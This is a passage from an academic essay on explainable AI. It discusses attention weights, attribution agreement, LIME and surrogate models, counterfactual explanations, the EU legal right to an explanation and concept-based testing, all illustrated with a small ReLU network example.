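Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between models for each case, and advises against giving any single model's explanation as the official reason if the average is below 0.5. But if a court assessed a defendant with one model, the defendant has an interest in knowing what that model used, even if four others would have used something else. A low average is still worth reporting, because the defendant can learn from it that the choice of model affected which facts counted.

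### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Many language-processing networks contain an attention mechanism, which calculates a weight for each word and uses the weights to combine information from the whole text. In 2019, researchers debated whether these weights explain which words mattered to the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores. For many texts, they could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same output.

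Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of another explanation doesn't disqualify the first. They also objected that the network would not have produced the replacement weights, since its attention is trained together with the rest of its parameters. So they trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. A simpler model performed better when given the original weights than when given the alternatives. On some datasets, however, weighting all words equally worked about as well as using trained weights, so there was little for attention to explain.

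In the running example, the two units have the values 3 and 1 at input (2, 1), and the output is 4. Setting both units to 2 would also give 4, so the output didn't require the values 3 and 1, even though they produced it. Similarly, if replacing a network's attention weights leaves its answer unchanged, the answer didn't require the weight to be concentrated on a certain word, but it may still have been concentrated there.

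Jain and Wallace's result is about identifiability, which means that the stated criteria single out one explanation. More than one set of weights can fit "weights that lead to this output", but only one fits "the weights the network calculated for this text". An ontic explanation can meet the second criterion and still be one of several true explanations, as the descriptions by units and by maximum were. This is a problem only if two explanations contradict each other or someone presents one as complete. The same applies if researchers find two circuits for one behaviour.

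### When agreement counts as evidence

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation is more trustworthy if different methods produce it in comparable contexts. Since all the methods could agree and still be wrong, Schuster and Boge first require each method to be consistent across related uses. The idea of looking for agreement comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who called truth "the intersection of independent lies". If several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, that result is unlikely to depend on any one of the assumptions.

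Attribution methods are often not independent in this sense. Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients from zero agree on any ReLU network without bias terms, whatever it has learned, so three matching heatmaps for such a network are no better evidence than one. LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed well on photographs, both cover up regions of the picture and fit a linear model to the results. If covering a region produces misleading network outputs, both methods are likely to be wrong in the same way.

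Methods that share an assumption can also share a mistake. For example, several methods that use a black baseline may all give the crow's feathers no credit. Checking that a method is consistent with itself would reveal this only if the analyst happened to vary the baseline. It would not have revealed the problem with guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps stayed much the same even when the network's weights were random. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency alone is not enough. But two methods that both traced the edges in a picture could each be consistent and also agree with each other, so their criteria must also require that an explanation change when the part of the network it describes changes.

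*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, and lets developers decide how much disagreement to accept. This may make a network easier to explain, but we can't infer anything from that agreement about the explanations of an ordinary network trained only for accuracy.

The proposal is also in some tension with the pluralism that Schuster and Boge defend, which holds that different purposes may call for different explanations. If that is right, two good methods will sometimes disagree, and requiring agreement would count against both. The proposal relies on the phrase "comparable contexts" to prevent this. To decide whether two contexts are comparable, an analyst has to go back to choices such as the baseline and the meaning of absence.

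Agreement is most informative when the second check could easily have come out differently if the explanation were false. Sundararajan and colleagues could run such a check on their molecule network by looking for the suspected fault in the architecture itself. A second gradient-based heatmap would probably have shown the same pattern whether or not the fault was there.

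## Surrogate models and explanations that are useful without being true

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a network's outputs. People can build one without access to the network's workings or any idea of where to look, though they need both to search inside a network for a suspected fault, as Sundararajan and colleagues did. A surrogate is also easy to check by giving it and the network the same input and comparing the results. The best-known method of this kind is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* and which uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

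### Fitting a simple model near one input

LIME works in five steps:

1. Describe the input in terms that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up a picture.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
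5. Fit a simple model to the network's outputs, counting errors on the heavily weighted copies most.

The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the scores that the user sees. In symbols, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the original input x and a copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues use the complexity penalty Ω to limit the number of words or patches in the simple model.

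When the inputs are numbers, an analyst can change them slightly instead of deleting them. For the running network at (2, 1), every sample within about 0.7 of the input has x1 larger than x2. The output there is 2·x1, so a linear model recovers the slopes (2, 0) exactly. Samples further away can fall in the region where x2 is larger and the slopes are (1, 1).

Suppose an analyst takes four samples that raise or lower one input by 0.5, and four that do the same by 2. The fitted slopes depend on which samples the analyst uses and how wide σ is:

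| Samples | σ | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of 0.5 only | Any | (2, 0) |
| All eight | 1 | (1.93, 0.07) |
| All eight | 3 | (1.77, 0.23) |
| Changes of 2 only | Any | (1.75, 0.25) |

The network does not have slopes of (1.75, 0.25) at any input. They are averages over large changes. For example, raising x1 from 0 to 4 while x2 stays at 1 increases the output by 7, or 1.75 per unit. The question being asked therefore depends on the neighbourhood, just as it depends on the step size when an analyst scores x2 by increasing it. A default value of σ sets the neighbourhood without the user choosing it.

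Switching features on and off raises a similar problem. If "off" means zero and the analyst switches off only one input at a time, the scores at (2, 1) are (3, 0). Averaging over every possible switch gives the Shapley values, (3.5, 0.5). LIME's distance weights give scores between the two if the linear model has a free constant term. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) compares weighting schemes like these and finds no reason to prefer any of them in advance.

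Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches can explain its decision, because the tone isn't in any one patch. And if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it well.

LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from a new collection of websites. A second version, trained after they had removed many misleading words, was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the pages. Someone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the worse classifier. LIME showed that the first one relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. People with no expertise in machine learning were good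 at picking the better classifier from such explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The students saw the same pictures twice, so a second look may account for part of the change. In both experiments, people benefited because LIME highlighted the right words or patches, and it mattered much less whether the linear model's coefficients were exactly right.

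### Explaining a network or replacing it

Near (2, 1), the surrogate 2·x1 gives the same output as the example network, so it correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the input. But it has no ReLU units and doesn't use x2, so it doesn't show how the network arrives at 4. It also gives 4 at (2, 3), where the network gives 5.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that surrogates are more like scientific models than like explanations. They compare them to Newtonian physics, which schoolchildren learn and engineers use every day, but which breaks down at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where a surrogate holds can use it to answer "what if" questions, but a lay user who is given it as an account of how the network works may be misled.

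The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted a model's properties into those known to match the thing modelled, those known not to match, and those not yet known either way. The formula 2·x1 matches the network's outputs near (2, 1) but lacks its units. An analyst who has sampled only nearby inputs doesn't yet know whether the formula also matches the output at (2, 3). The unknown properties are the dangerous ones, because the formula doesn't show where it stops working.

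A surrogate can be true as well as useful if it states the conditions under which it holds, although Mittelstadt and colleagues also quote the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. In the running example, the network's output is twice x1 whenever x2 lies between −x1 and x1. That statement is as simple as most explanations, and it is false only without the condition. Nobody can state the condition so exactly for a large network, but an analyst can report which samples the surrogate was fitted to and how large its errors were, then test the surrogate on new samples from the range that interests the user. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit, and this should be standard practice.

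Philosophers call a deliberate simplification an idealisation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) draws on Emily Sullivan's work separating idealisations from deceptive explanations of AI. In her view, falsehood alone doesn't deprive an idealisation of its value. On the accounts Oh and Jin discuss, an idealisation is valuable because it helps people discern something about its target that would otherwise be hard to see.

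The earlier rule "add the inputs and then add one" leaves out the ReLU units, as does 2·x1. But only 2·x1 also gives the right output at the neighbouring inputs, so we can learn something about the network from it. Anyone who presented the first rule as an explanation would be deceiving people, perhaps including themselves.

Another philosopher, John Zerilli, defends explanations that are interpretable without being fully realistic. This seems right when the explanation is unrealistic only about things the user didn't ask about. Someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in the input loses nothing if the surrogate doesn't represent the network's units. A researcher trying to repair one of those units would need a different explanation.

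Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that surrogates are self-defeating. In their view, if a surrogate doesn't match the network completely and faithfully, the relation between the two is opaque, so we need a third model to explain it, then a fourth, and so on endlessly. If the surrogate does match, the network has become interpretable and no longer needs one.

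Both halves of this dilemma are mistaken. An incomplete surrogate can have a clear relation to the network, as 2·x1 does. Where the relation is unclear, we can run both models on the same inputs and measure how much they disagree, and a third model would add nothing to that comparison. A surrogate that made the network understandable wouldn't be pointless either, because that is its purpose.

### A theory that has to fit every observation

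Most surrogates have some error, and people usually discard them after answering one question. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose keeping a single surrogate for as long as the network is in use and correcting it whenever it disagrees with the network. They base this proposal on constructive empiricism, the view of science that van Fraassen defends in *The Scientific Image*. On this view, a theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observable phenomena, but it need not be true about things nobody can observe. Accepting a theory means believing that it is adequate and committing to work with it. Among adequate theories, scientists may choose the one they find most useful.

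A surrogate is adequate if it gives the same output as the network for every recorded input. A single mismatch requires a revision. Suppose an analyst has recorded the example network's outputs only for positive inputs with x1 larger than x2. The theory 2·x1 fits all of them. An output of 5 at (2, 3) refutes it, and the analyst can move to x1 + max(x1, x2). An output of 4 at (1, −3) then refutes that theory. Müller and colleagues require a documented procedure for such revisions and a record, open to inspection by outsiders, of the observations and design choices.

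They demonstrate the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds a theory out of boxes, which are rules that each assign a label to abalones whose measurements fall within certain limits. For every abalone, CoBoT records the network's label and runs LIME to find up to three features that most support that label. Each combination of features has its own set of boxes.

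A new abalone can force a revision in several ways:

- If its combination of features is new, CoBoT creates a box for it.
- If it falls outside the existing boxes for that combination, CoBoT tries to stretch a box with the right label to include it, and otherwise gives it a box of its own.
- If it falls inside a box with the wrong label, CoBoT breaks up that box and regroups the abalones in it.
- If it has the same values as an earlier abalone on the chosen features but a different label, CoBoT allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds the whole theory.

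After 4,177 abalone examples, CoBoT had revised the theory 187 times, and three features per rule had always been enough. The theory then consisted of 20 boxes covering 16 combinations of features, and it agreed with the network every time.

Needing only 20 boxes is an improvement on a table listing all 4,177 abalones, which would also have been adequate, but it is less impressive than it looks. With 20 boxes for 16 combinations, at least 12 combinations had just one box and therefore one label. For those, the features LIME picked were enough to determine the label. LIME picks the features by explaining the class that the network has already predicted, so the boxes can't classify a new abalone without first running the network. Some of their success may also come from the label's influence on the LIME scores.

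Calling the scores observations is also odd, because they depend on LIME's settings, here a kernel width of 1.93 and 5,000 samples for each abalone. With another width, the same network could have yielded different scores and so a different theory. Müller and colleagues include the scores because many different surrogates can match the same labels, and extra observations narrow the choice. An earlier version of the proposal, *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, used them to ensure that the boxes reflected the network's actual reasoning. The 2026 paper rightly makes no such claim.

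The earlier version also required the theory to predict well on new data, whereas the later one requires agreement only with what people have already observed. Van Fraassen sets a higher standard, under which an adequate theory fits all observable phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. By that standard, each of the 187 revisions showed that the theory at the time was inadequate. Passing a test on new data can't prove adequacy in his sense either, but it is a better reason to believe in it than a fit that the algorithm guarantees.

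Neural networks differ in a deeper way from the cases that constructive empiricism addresses. Van Fraassen is cautious about things nobody can see, such as electrons, but anyone with a copy of the running network can read off the values 3 and 1 in its units. If those values count as observations, a theory that predicts only outputs leaves out part of the evidence. Müller and colleagues allow measurements besides inputs and outputs, so an analyst using their framework can choose whether to include the units. Keeping to outputs makes most sense for people who can't see inside the network, such as customers of a company that keeps its network secret.

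An auditor can accept and use the boxes without believing that the network uses them. For example, the auditor can look up the rule for a batch of abalones or check whether the network has treated different groups consistently. The auditor can also say that every recorded abalone with these measurements, and with the same features picked out by LIME, received this label. But the auditor can't conclude that the network gave the label because it applied the rule, or that the next abalone in the same box must get the same label.

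### From the network to the world

The abalone network correctly labeled only 64% of the cases that Müller and colleagues held out for testing, so a theory that reproduces all the network's labels also reproduces its mistakes. When a network predicts much more accurately, scientists may be tempted to treat an explanation of the network as an explanation of nature.

Scientists typically have a reliable network, whose predictions match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation of that network. Oh and Jin argue that even if both are perfect, together they don't give scientists knowledge of how the phenomenon the network predicts actually works.

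Their first case is a study of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which showed that the heatmaps were faithful. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

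Testing a network at new hospitals can't expose every fault of this kind. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, sick patients always lie in a certain position for the X-ray. A network that recognises the position will then predict as well as one that recognises the disease. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They would have to create one or find a ward that puts everybody in the same position, and either way they would already need to know something about the disease or the patients that isn't in the network's record.

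In the third case, the network matches the phenomenon for every input. If a natural process followed the same rule as the running network for non-negative inputs, that network and its equivalent, 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), would both predict it perfectly. We could describe each network faithfully, but the descriptions would differ, and the networks' predictions would not show which description, if either, resembled the process.

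This argument is convincing for mechanisms but goes too far for what Oh and Jin call counterfactual organisation, meaning what would happen if something changed. If the match covers cases in which researchers change the inputs, then both networks correctly predict the effects of those changes, whatever goes on inside them. Oh and Jin could reply that researchers have to intervene in the world to find out whether the match extends that far. This is true and supports their broader point that the evidence has to come from outside the explanation.

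They reject the strong claim that an explained network shows science how a phenomenon actually works. They accept the weaker claim that it suggests how the phenomenon might work, provided there is outside support, such as an established theory or a possible experiment. Without that support, a highlighted feature may be just a quirk of the training data. Examining the network in more detail, for instance by identifying a circuit instead of producing a heatmap, can teach us more about the network but doesn't remove this problem.

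Durán holds that the structure of a genuine explanation doesn't depend on the audience, but he doesn't think that believing a network's output requires such an explanation. According to his "computational reliabilism", people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable process whose workings they can't see. Evidence of reliability includes sound engineering, expert assessment and acceptance by scientific communities. Oh and Jin agree with him about predictions. A well-tested network's prediction may give a doctor good reason to believe that a patient is ill, even if the doctor has no idea what the illness does to the lungs.

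Afroogh and colleagues argue, more radically, that XAI, as a science, should give its users scientific explanations grounded in facts about the world, and that existing methods explain only the model. If LIME highlights age in a loan decision, for example, it doesn't show that age affects whether people repay. They recommend that experts verify and certify what AI systems do, as regulators do with medicines such as paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

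The point about age is correct, but a network is also part of the world. An applicant who asks why a bank's model refused a loan is asking about an actual event, so a faithful explanation of the model addresses the applicant's question. Afroogh and colleagues themselves want researchers to keep studying how models work, as long as they don't present the results as explanations of something else.

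They also cite evidence that explanations can do harm. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system that came with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias. But this doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop, since the biased advice could have caused it by itself.

### Explanations as hypotheses to test

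Oh had defended explanations of this kind two years before writing the critique with Jin. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that they can lead to scientific understanding even though they only approximate the network, if researchers state the limits of the explanations and test what they suggest. Oh calls the first condition "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits.

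His example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of pancreas. Researchers have traditionally concentrated on the beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network focused on two other kinds of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain all these hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from islets to fat cells directly and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

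The measurement does not depend on the network, so the islets would still have been closer to the fat cells even if LIME or a heatmap had been wrong about what the network used. The explanation was useful because it helped the researchers decide where to look, which is just what the weak reading allows. The distance might be a cause of the disease, an effect of it or neither, so Oh's suggestion that the study helps us understand how the disease develops is premature. Klein and colleagues' idea that signals from the fat cells affect the islets is a hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

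Oh's two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Oh already required scientific tests in the first, and argues in the second that evidence of that kind is what justifies claims about nature. Neither paper provides a rule for how much testing is enough, and Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet. For a surrogate of a network, we can at least state a range and an error, but there is no comparable number for how well a network's inner workings resemble a disease.

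Treating explanations as hypotheses also answers part of the case for replacing them with verification. The newsgroup classifier scored 94% accuracy on an ordinary check, and only a test on a new set of websites showed how poor it was. People who knew that it relied on the word "Posting" had a reason to run that second test. Without an explanation, a verifier would have had to guess which of many possible changes in the data might make the classifier fail.

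## Counterfactual explanations and the legal right to an explanation

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what would have got them the loan, and may not care how the bank's model works or how well a simpler model imitates it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people answers to this question, called counterfactual explanations. In the paper's example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check this by changing the income to £45,000 and leaving everything else the same.

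Wachter and colleagues take the idea of a counterfactual explanation from the philosophy of knowledge. If someone believes p but would stop if q were false, then q explains their belief. For example, if someone trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust even though it doesn't make her trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision describes what the model responds to, even if the model is wrong about who will repay.

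For a counterfactual explanation to be true or false, the model only needs to have a definite output for inputs that nobody has tried, which a network's formula guarantees. Checking the explanation requires running the model on those inputs, which the bank can do but the applicant usually cannot.

### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues reverse the procedure used in training, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input x until they reach an altered input x′ that solves

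min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person would have liked and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises changing the input. In practice, the software solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

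MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Dividing by it reduces the penalty for changing a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce solutions that are easier to explain because they change only a few features.

Suppose a lender uses the running network as a risk score and refuses anyone with an output of 3 or more. Let x1 be a debt that the applicant failed to repay years ago and x2 her current debt, both in thousands of pounds. At (2, 1) the output is 4, so the lender refuses. If the desired output is 2.9 and both median deviations are 1, the search gives these results:

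| λ | x1 | x2 | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.575 | 1 | 3.15 | Refuse |
| 10 | 1.4625 | 1 | 2.925 | Accept |
| 100 | 1.45125 | 1 | 2.9025 | Accept |

With λ at 1, the search stops too early, because missing the target adds less to the loss than changing the input further would. Any x1 just under 1.5 would reverse the decision, so strictly there is no closest counterfactual, because there is always another value closer to 1.5.

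No change to x2 alone reverses the decision. With x1 at 2, the output is 4 for any current debt up to £2,000 and rises beyond that. If the applicant can change only x2, she therefore gets no counterfactual explanation she can act on, though someone else with the same data and the same network might.

But the fact about x1 could still help her. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change, and these aims require different information. If the lender's records are wrong and the old debt was really £1,400, the applicant has grounds to contest the refusal, because the output at (1.4, 1) is 2.8. Removing every unalterable feature from the explanation would hide this from her. It would also help her to know that paying off her current debt won't make a difference.

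### Many true counterfactuals

A decision usually has many counterfactuals because many inputs lead to the other decision. For non-negative inputs, the lender accepts everyone with x1 below 1.5 and x1 + x2 below 3. Every point in that region is a counterfactual for the applicant at (2, 1), but all of them have x1 below 1.5, so the smallest change is the same however the distance weights the two features.

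An applicant at (1, 2.5) is in a different position. The output is 3.5, and lowering either debt by just over £500 reverses the decision. Here the measure of distance determines which change counts as smallest:

| Distance | Change that just reaches an output of 3 |
|---|---|
| Absolute differences, if x1 varies more in the data | Lower x1 to 0.5 |
| Absolute differences, if x2 varies more in the data | Lower x2 to 2 |
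| Squared differences, unscaled | Lower x1 to 0.75 and x2 to 2.25 |

The applicant would get the loan by going slightly further in any of these directions. The network is the same in all three rows, and the answer in each row is true.

Wachter and colleagues found much larger differences with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 when measured by unscaled squared differences. When the researchers scaled each feature by its spread in the data, these became 2.9 and 34.1. For another student, the unscaled distance gave a grade average of −1.6. The comparison covers only five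 students, so it can't show how often the choice of distance measure matters this much, but it does show that a careless choice can produce useless advice even when the calculation is correct.

A counterfactual has to be plausible as well as close to the original input, and image classifiers show why most clearly. A barely visible change to a picture may be enough to change its label from one object to another. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding the smallest such change, called an adversarial perturbation, is the same problem as finding the nearest counterfactual. They suggest that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they want a better description of that space before anyone relies on counterfactuals for pictures. Someone who wants to know why a network labels a picture "cat" will learn little from a change they can barely see. But the same change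 is an important finding for an engineer worried about attacks, so how much plausibility matters depends partly on the question.

Feasibility depends even more on the person. A student can retake an exam but can't change her race, and a higher income may require a new career. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such linked changes together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation, but their basic definition holds all other variables constant. If an applicant reaches the stated income by changing jobs, and the model also uses time in the current job, she may still be rejected. The lender may also have replaced the model by then.

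People can also act on an explanation without changing the input. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions these professionals would take using information from an AI system, including phoning a pharmacist, talking to a colleague and trusting the system more. The interviewees would use such systems rather than be affected by their decisions, but an applicant who asks a lender to correct a record is also acting on an explanation.

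Whether a given change reverses the decision is an objective fact about the network. Whether that change is the smallest one that does so also depends on how the analyst chooses to measure distance. Whether it is worth reporting depends on what the person wants to do and can do.

### Choosing the answer that suits the lender

The lender usually makes the last two choices. It could tell the applicant at (1, 2.5) that she would have got the loan if her old unpaid debt had been under £500. This is true, but she can't change the past, and the lender has not told her that paying off a little over £500 of her current debt would have worked as well. Running the model would confirm the statement without exposing the omission. The omission can also be unintentional, because the recommended distance automatically selects the unhelpful explanation if old debts vary more than current ones in the lender's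 data.

Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may mention only correct data that the person can't alter, and recommend giving several different ones. This would help the applicant at (1, 2.5), unless the lender chose them all to make the same point. Letting applicants ask about changes they choose themselves would be a better safeguard, although a lender might object that enough questions would reveal the model.

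Selecting which counterfactuals to publish could also hide discrimination, as the law school network shows. When the researchers allowed race to take only its two valid values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network treated them differently because of their race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged. Someone who published only these would give the impression that the network ignored race, even though every explanation was correct. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. Mattioli and colleagues mention a similar risk for explanations in general, and call explanations that make an unfair model look fair "fairwashed". The law school example shows that a provider could mislead people in this way, but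 not how often any provider does.

### Is a counterfactual only about the original input?

Mattioli and colleagues classify counterfactual explanations as contemporary realist because they "correspond solely to the original input data". This is hard to accept, because the claim that the applicant at (2, 1) would have got the loan with x1 at 1.4 is about two inputs, and it would be false if the network's output at (1.4, 1) were 3.5. Counterfactual explanations should therefore be classified as postmodern, by the same standard that made integrated gradients postmodern.

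Mattioli and colleagues might reply that with integrated gradients the analyst supplies the baseline in advance, whereas the search for a counterfactual uses the network itself to find the second input. The result therefore shows how far the original input is from a different decision. This is a real difference, but someone still has to choose a distance measure, just as someone has to choose a baseline for integrated gradients.

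Counterfactual explanations fit with realism because the network has a definite output at (1.4, 1) whether or not anyone asks for it. This does not require a refusal to have a single correct counterfactual explanation, and Mattioli and colleagues note that one could always provide arbitrarily many.

### What the Court of Justice requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and offered counterfactuals partly as a way for companies to do more than the law required. That reading has been out of date since 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Article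 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and when CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

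The Court answered that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. This requires a faithful explanation, and it assumes a realist view, because an account of how the agency arrived at its assessment can be wrong only if there is a fact about how it did so. If the assessment that led to the refusal didn't weight her data equally, the "equal weighting" explanation fails, however clear it is. The Court added that if the Vienna court establishes the difference between the two results, CK's right also covers an explanation of that difference. An explanation based on a surrogate model would presumably also have to be faithful to the procedure actually applied.

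The second requirement is that the person who receives the explanation can understand it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed the scoring formula among the minimum information that CK should get. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. With the formula and her own data, CK could in principle deduce her score, and that deduction comes close to an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. But the right exists to let her state her view and contest the decision, and a deduction she can't follow doesn't help her do either.

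The Court's view on this point is pragmatic, but only about how the explanation presents the facts. A company must explain its procedure even if it is complex, and the explanation, however simple, must describe the procedure the company actually used. Harding and colleagues combine realism with the pragmatic account in a similar way.

The two requirements could conflict if "actually applied" meant every operation inside the network. The running network and its equivalent, 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), carry out different operations but produce the same score as each other whenever the inputs are non-negative. Since the Court doesn't want a description of all the steps, an applicant probably couldn't demand to know which of the two the lender used. "Procedure and principles" more plausibly refers to which data count and how they affect the result.

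That reading also fits the Court's third point, which comes closest to counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation consists of facts about what the result depends on. The Court allows this approach but doesn't require it. It also doesn't mention the nearest counterfactual, and "extent" suggests something broader than one altered input.

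A single counterfactual could also fail to meet another requirement of the judgment, that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. At (2, 1), the nearest counterfactual changes only x1, although the network also uses x2. The lender could meet both requirements by listing the two debts as inputs and stating that an old debt under £1,500 would have reversed the decision, but that no change to the current debt alone would have. In its non-binding press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court goes slightly further, stating that people must also understand how the system used their data.

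CK can't easily check whether the agency's explanation is true, and the Court gave part of this task to data protection authorities and courts. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to one of them, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets in such cases is incompatible with this procedure. The procedure might also limit how far providers can choose counterfactuals to suit themselves, because a judge who has seen the formula can notice that an explanation mentions only data that can't be changed.

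### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to certain decisions that significantly affect the person asking and that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services.

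It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they apply, so nobody can use the right before then. A court may have to settle this.

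The two laws also differ in what they require someone to explain. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part. Suppose a bank employee sees the network's output of 4 and refuses the loan, but would have accepted an applicant with the same score and a permanent job. A counterfactual for the network would correctly state how to get the output below 3. It would leave out the permanent job, which isn't an input to the network but would have reversed the decision.

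## Explanations built from human concepts and fitted to a listener

The lender's counterfactuals were easy to understand because the network's inputs, two debts, already meant something to the applicant. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and few people would learn anything if told that pixel 4,017 was too bright. Some methods therefore express explanations in human concepts, such as stripes or black wings. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to a given concept, so it matters whether researchers found the concept in the network, imposed it by training, or took it from the user.

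### Where the concepts come from

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The method lets the user choose the concept and does not change the network. To test for stripes, the user supplies some pictures that show stripes and some that don't. Software records the values of the units in one layer for each picture and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It then calculates, for each zebra picture, whether the output for "zebra" would rise if the unit values moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the output would rise.

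The choice of examples can change the TCAV score even when the network stays the same. Suppose the concept is "large x2" in the running network, and the user gives (3, 2) as an example and (3, 0) as a counterexample. The two units have the values (5, 1) and (3, 3), so the concept's direction raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount. The output is the sum of the units, so moving in this direction doesn't change it, and the TCAV score is 0. With (2, 0) as the counterexample, the direction raises the first unit three times as much as it lowers the second, and the score is 100%. Both counterexamples have a small x2, but the second also has a smaller x1 than the example. Real users supply many pictures, and TCAV compares the result with those for directions from random pictures. This guards against chance, but not against a consistent difference between examples and counterexamples,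 like the one in x1 here.

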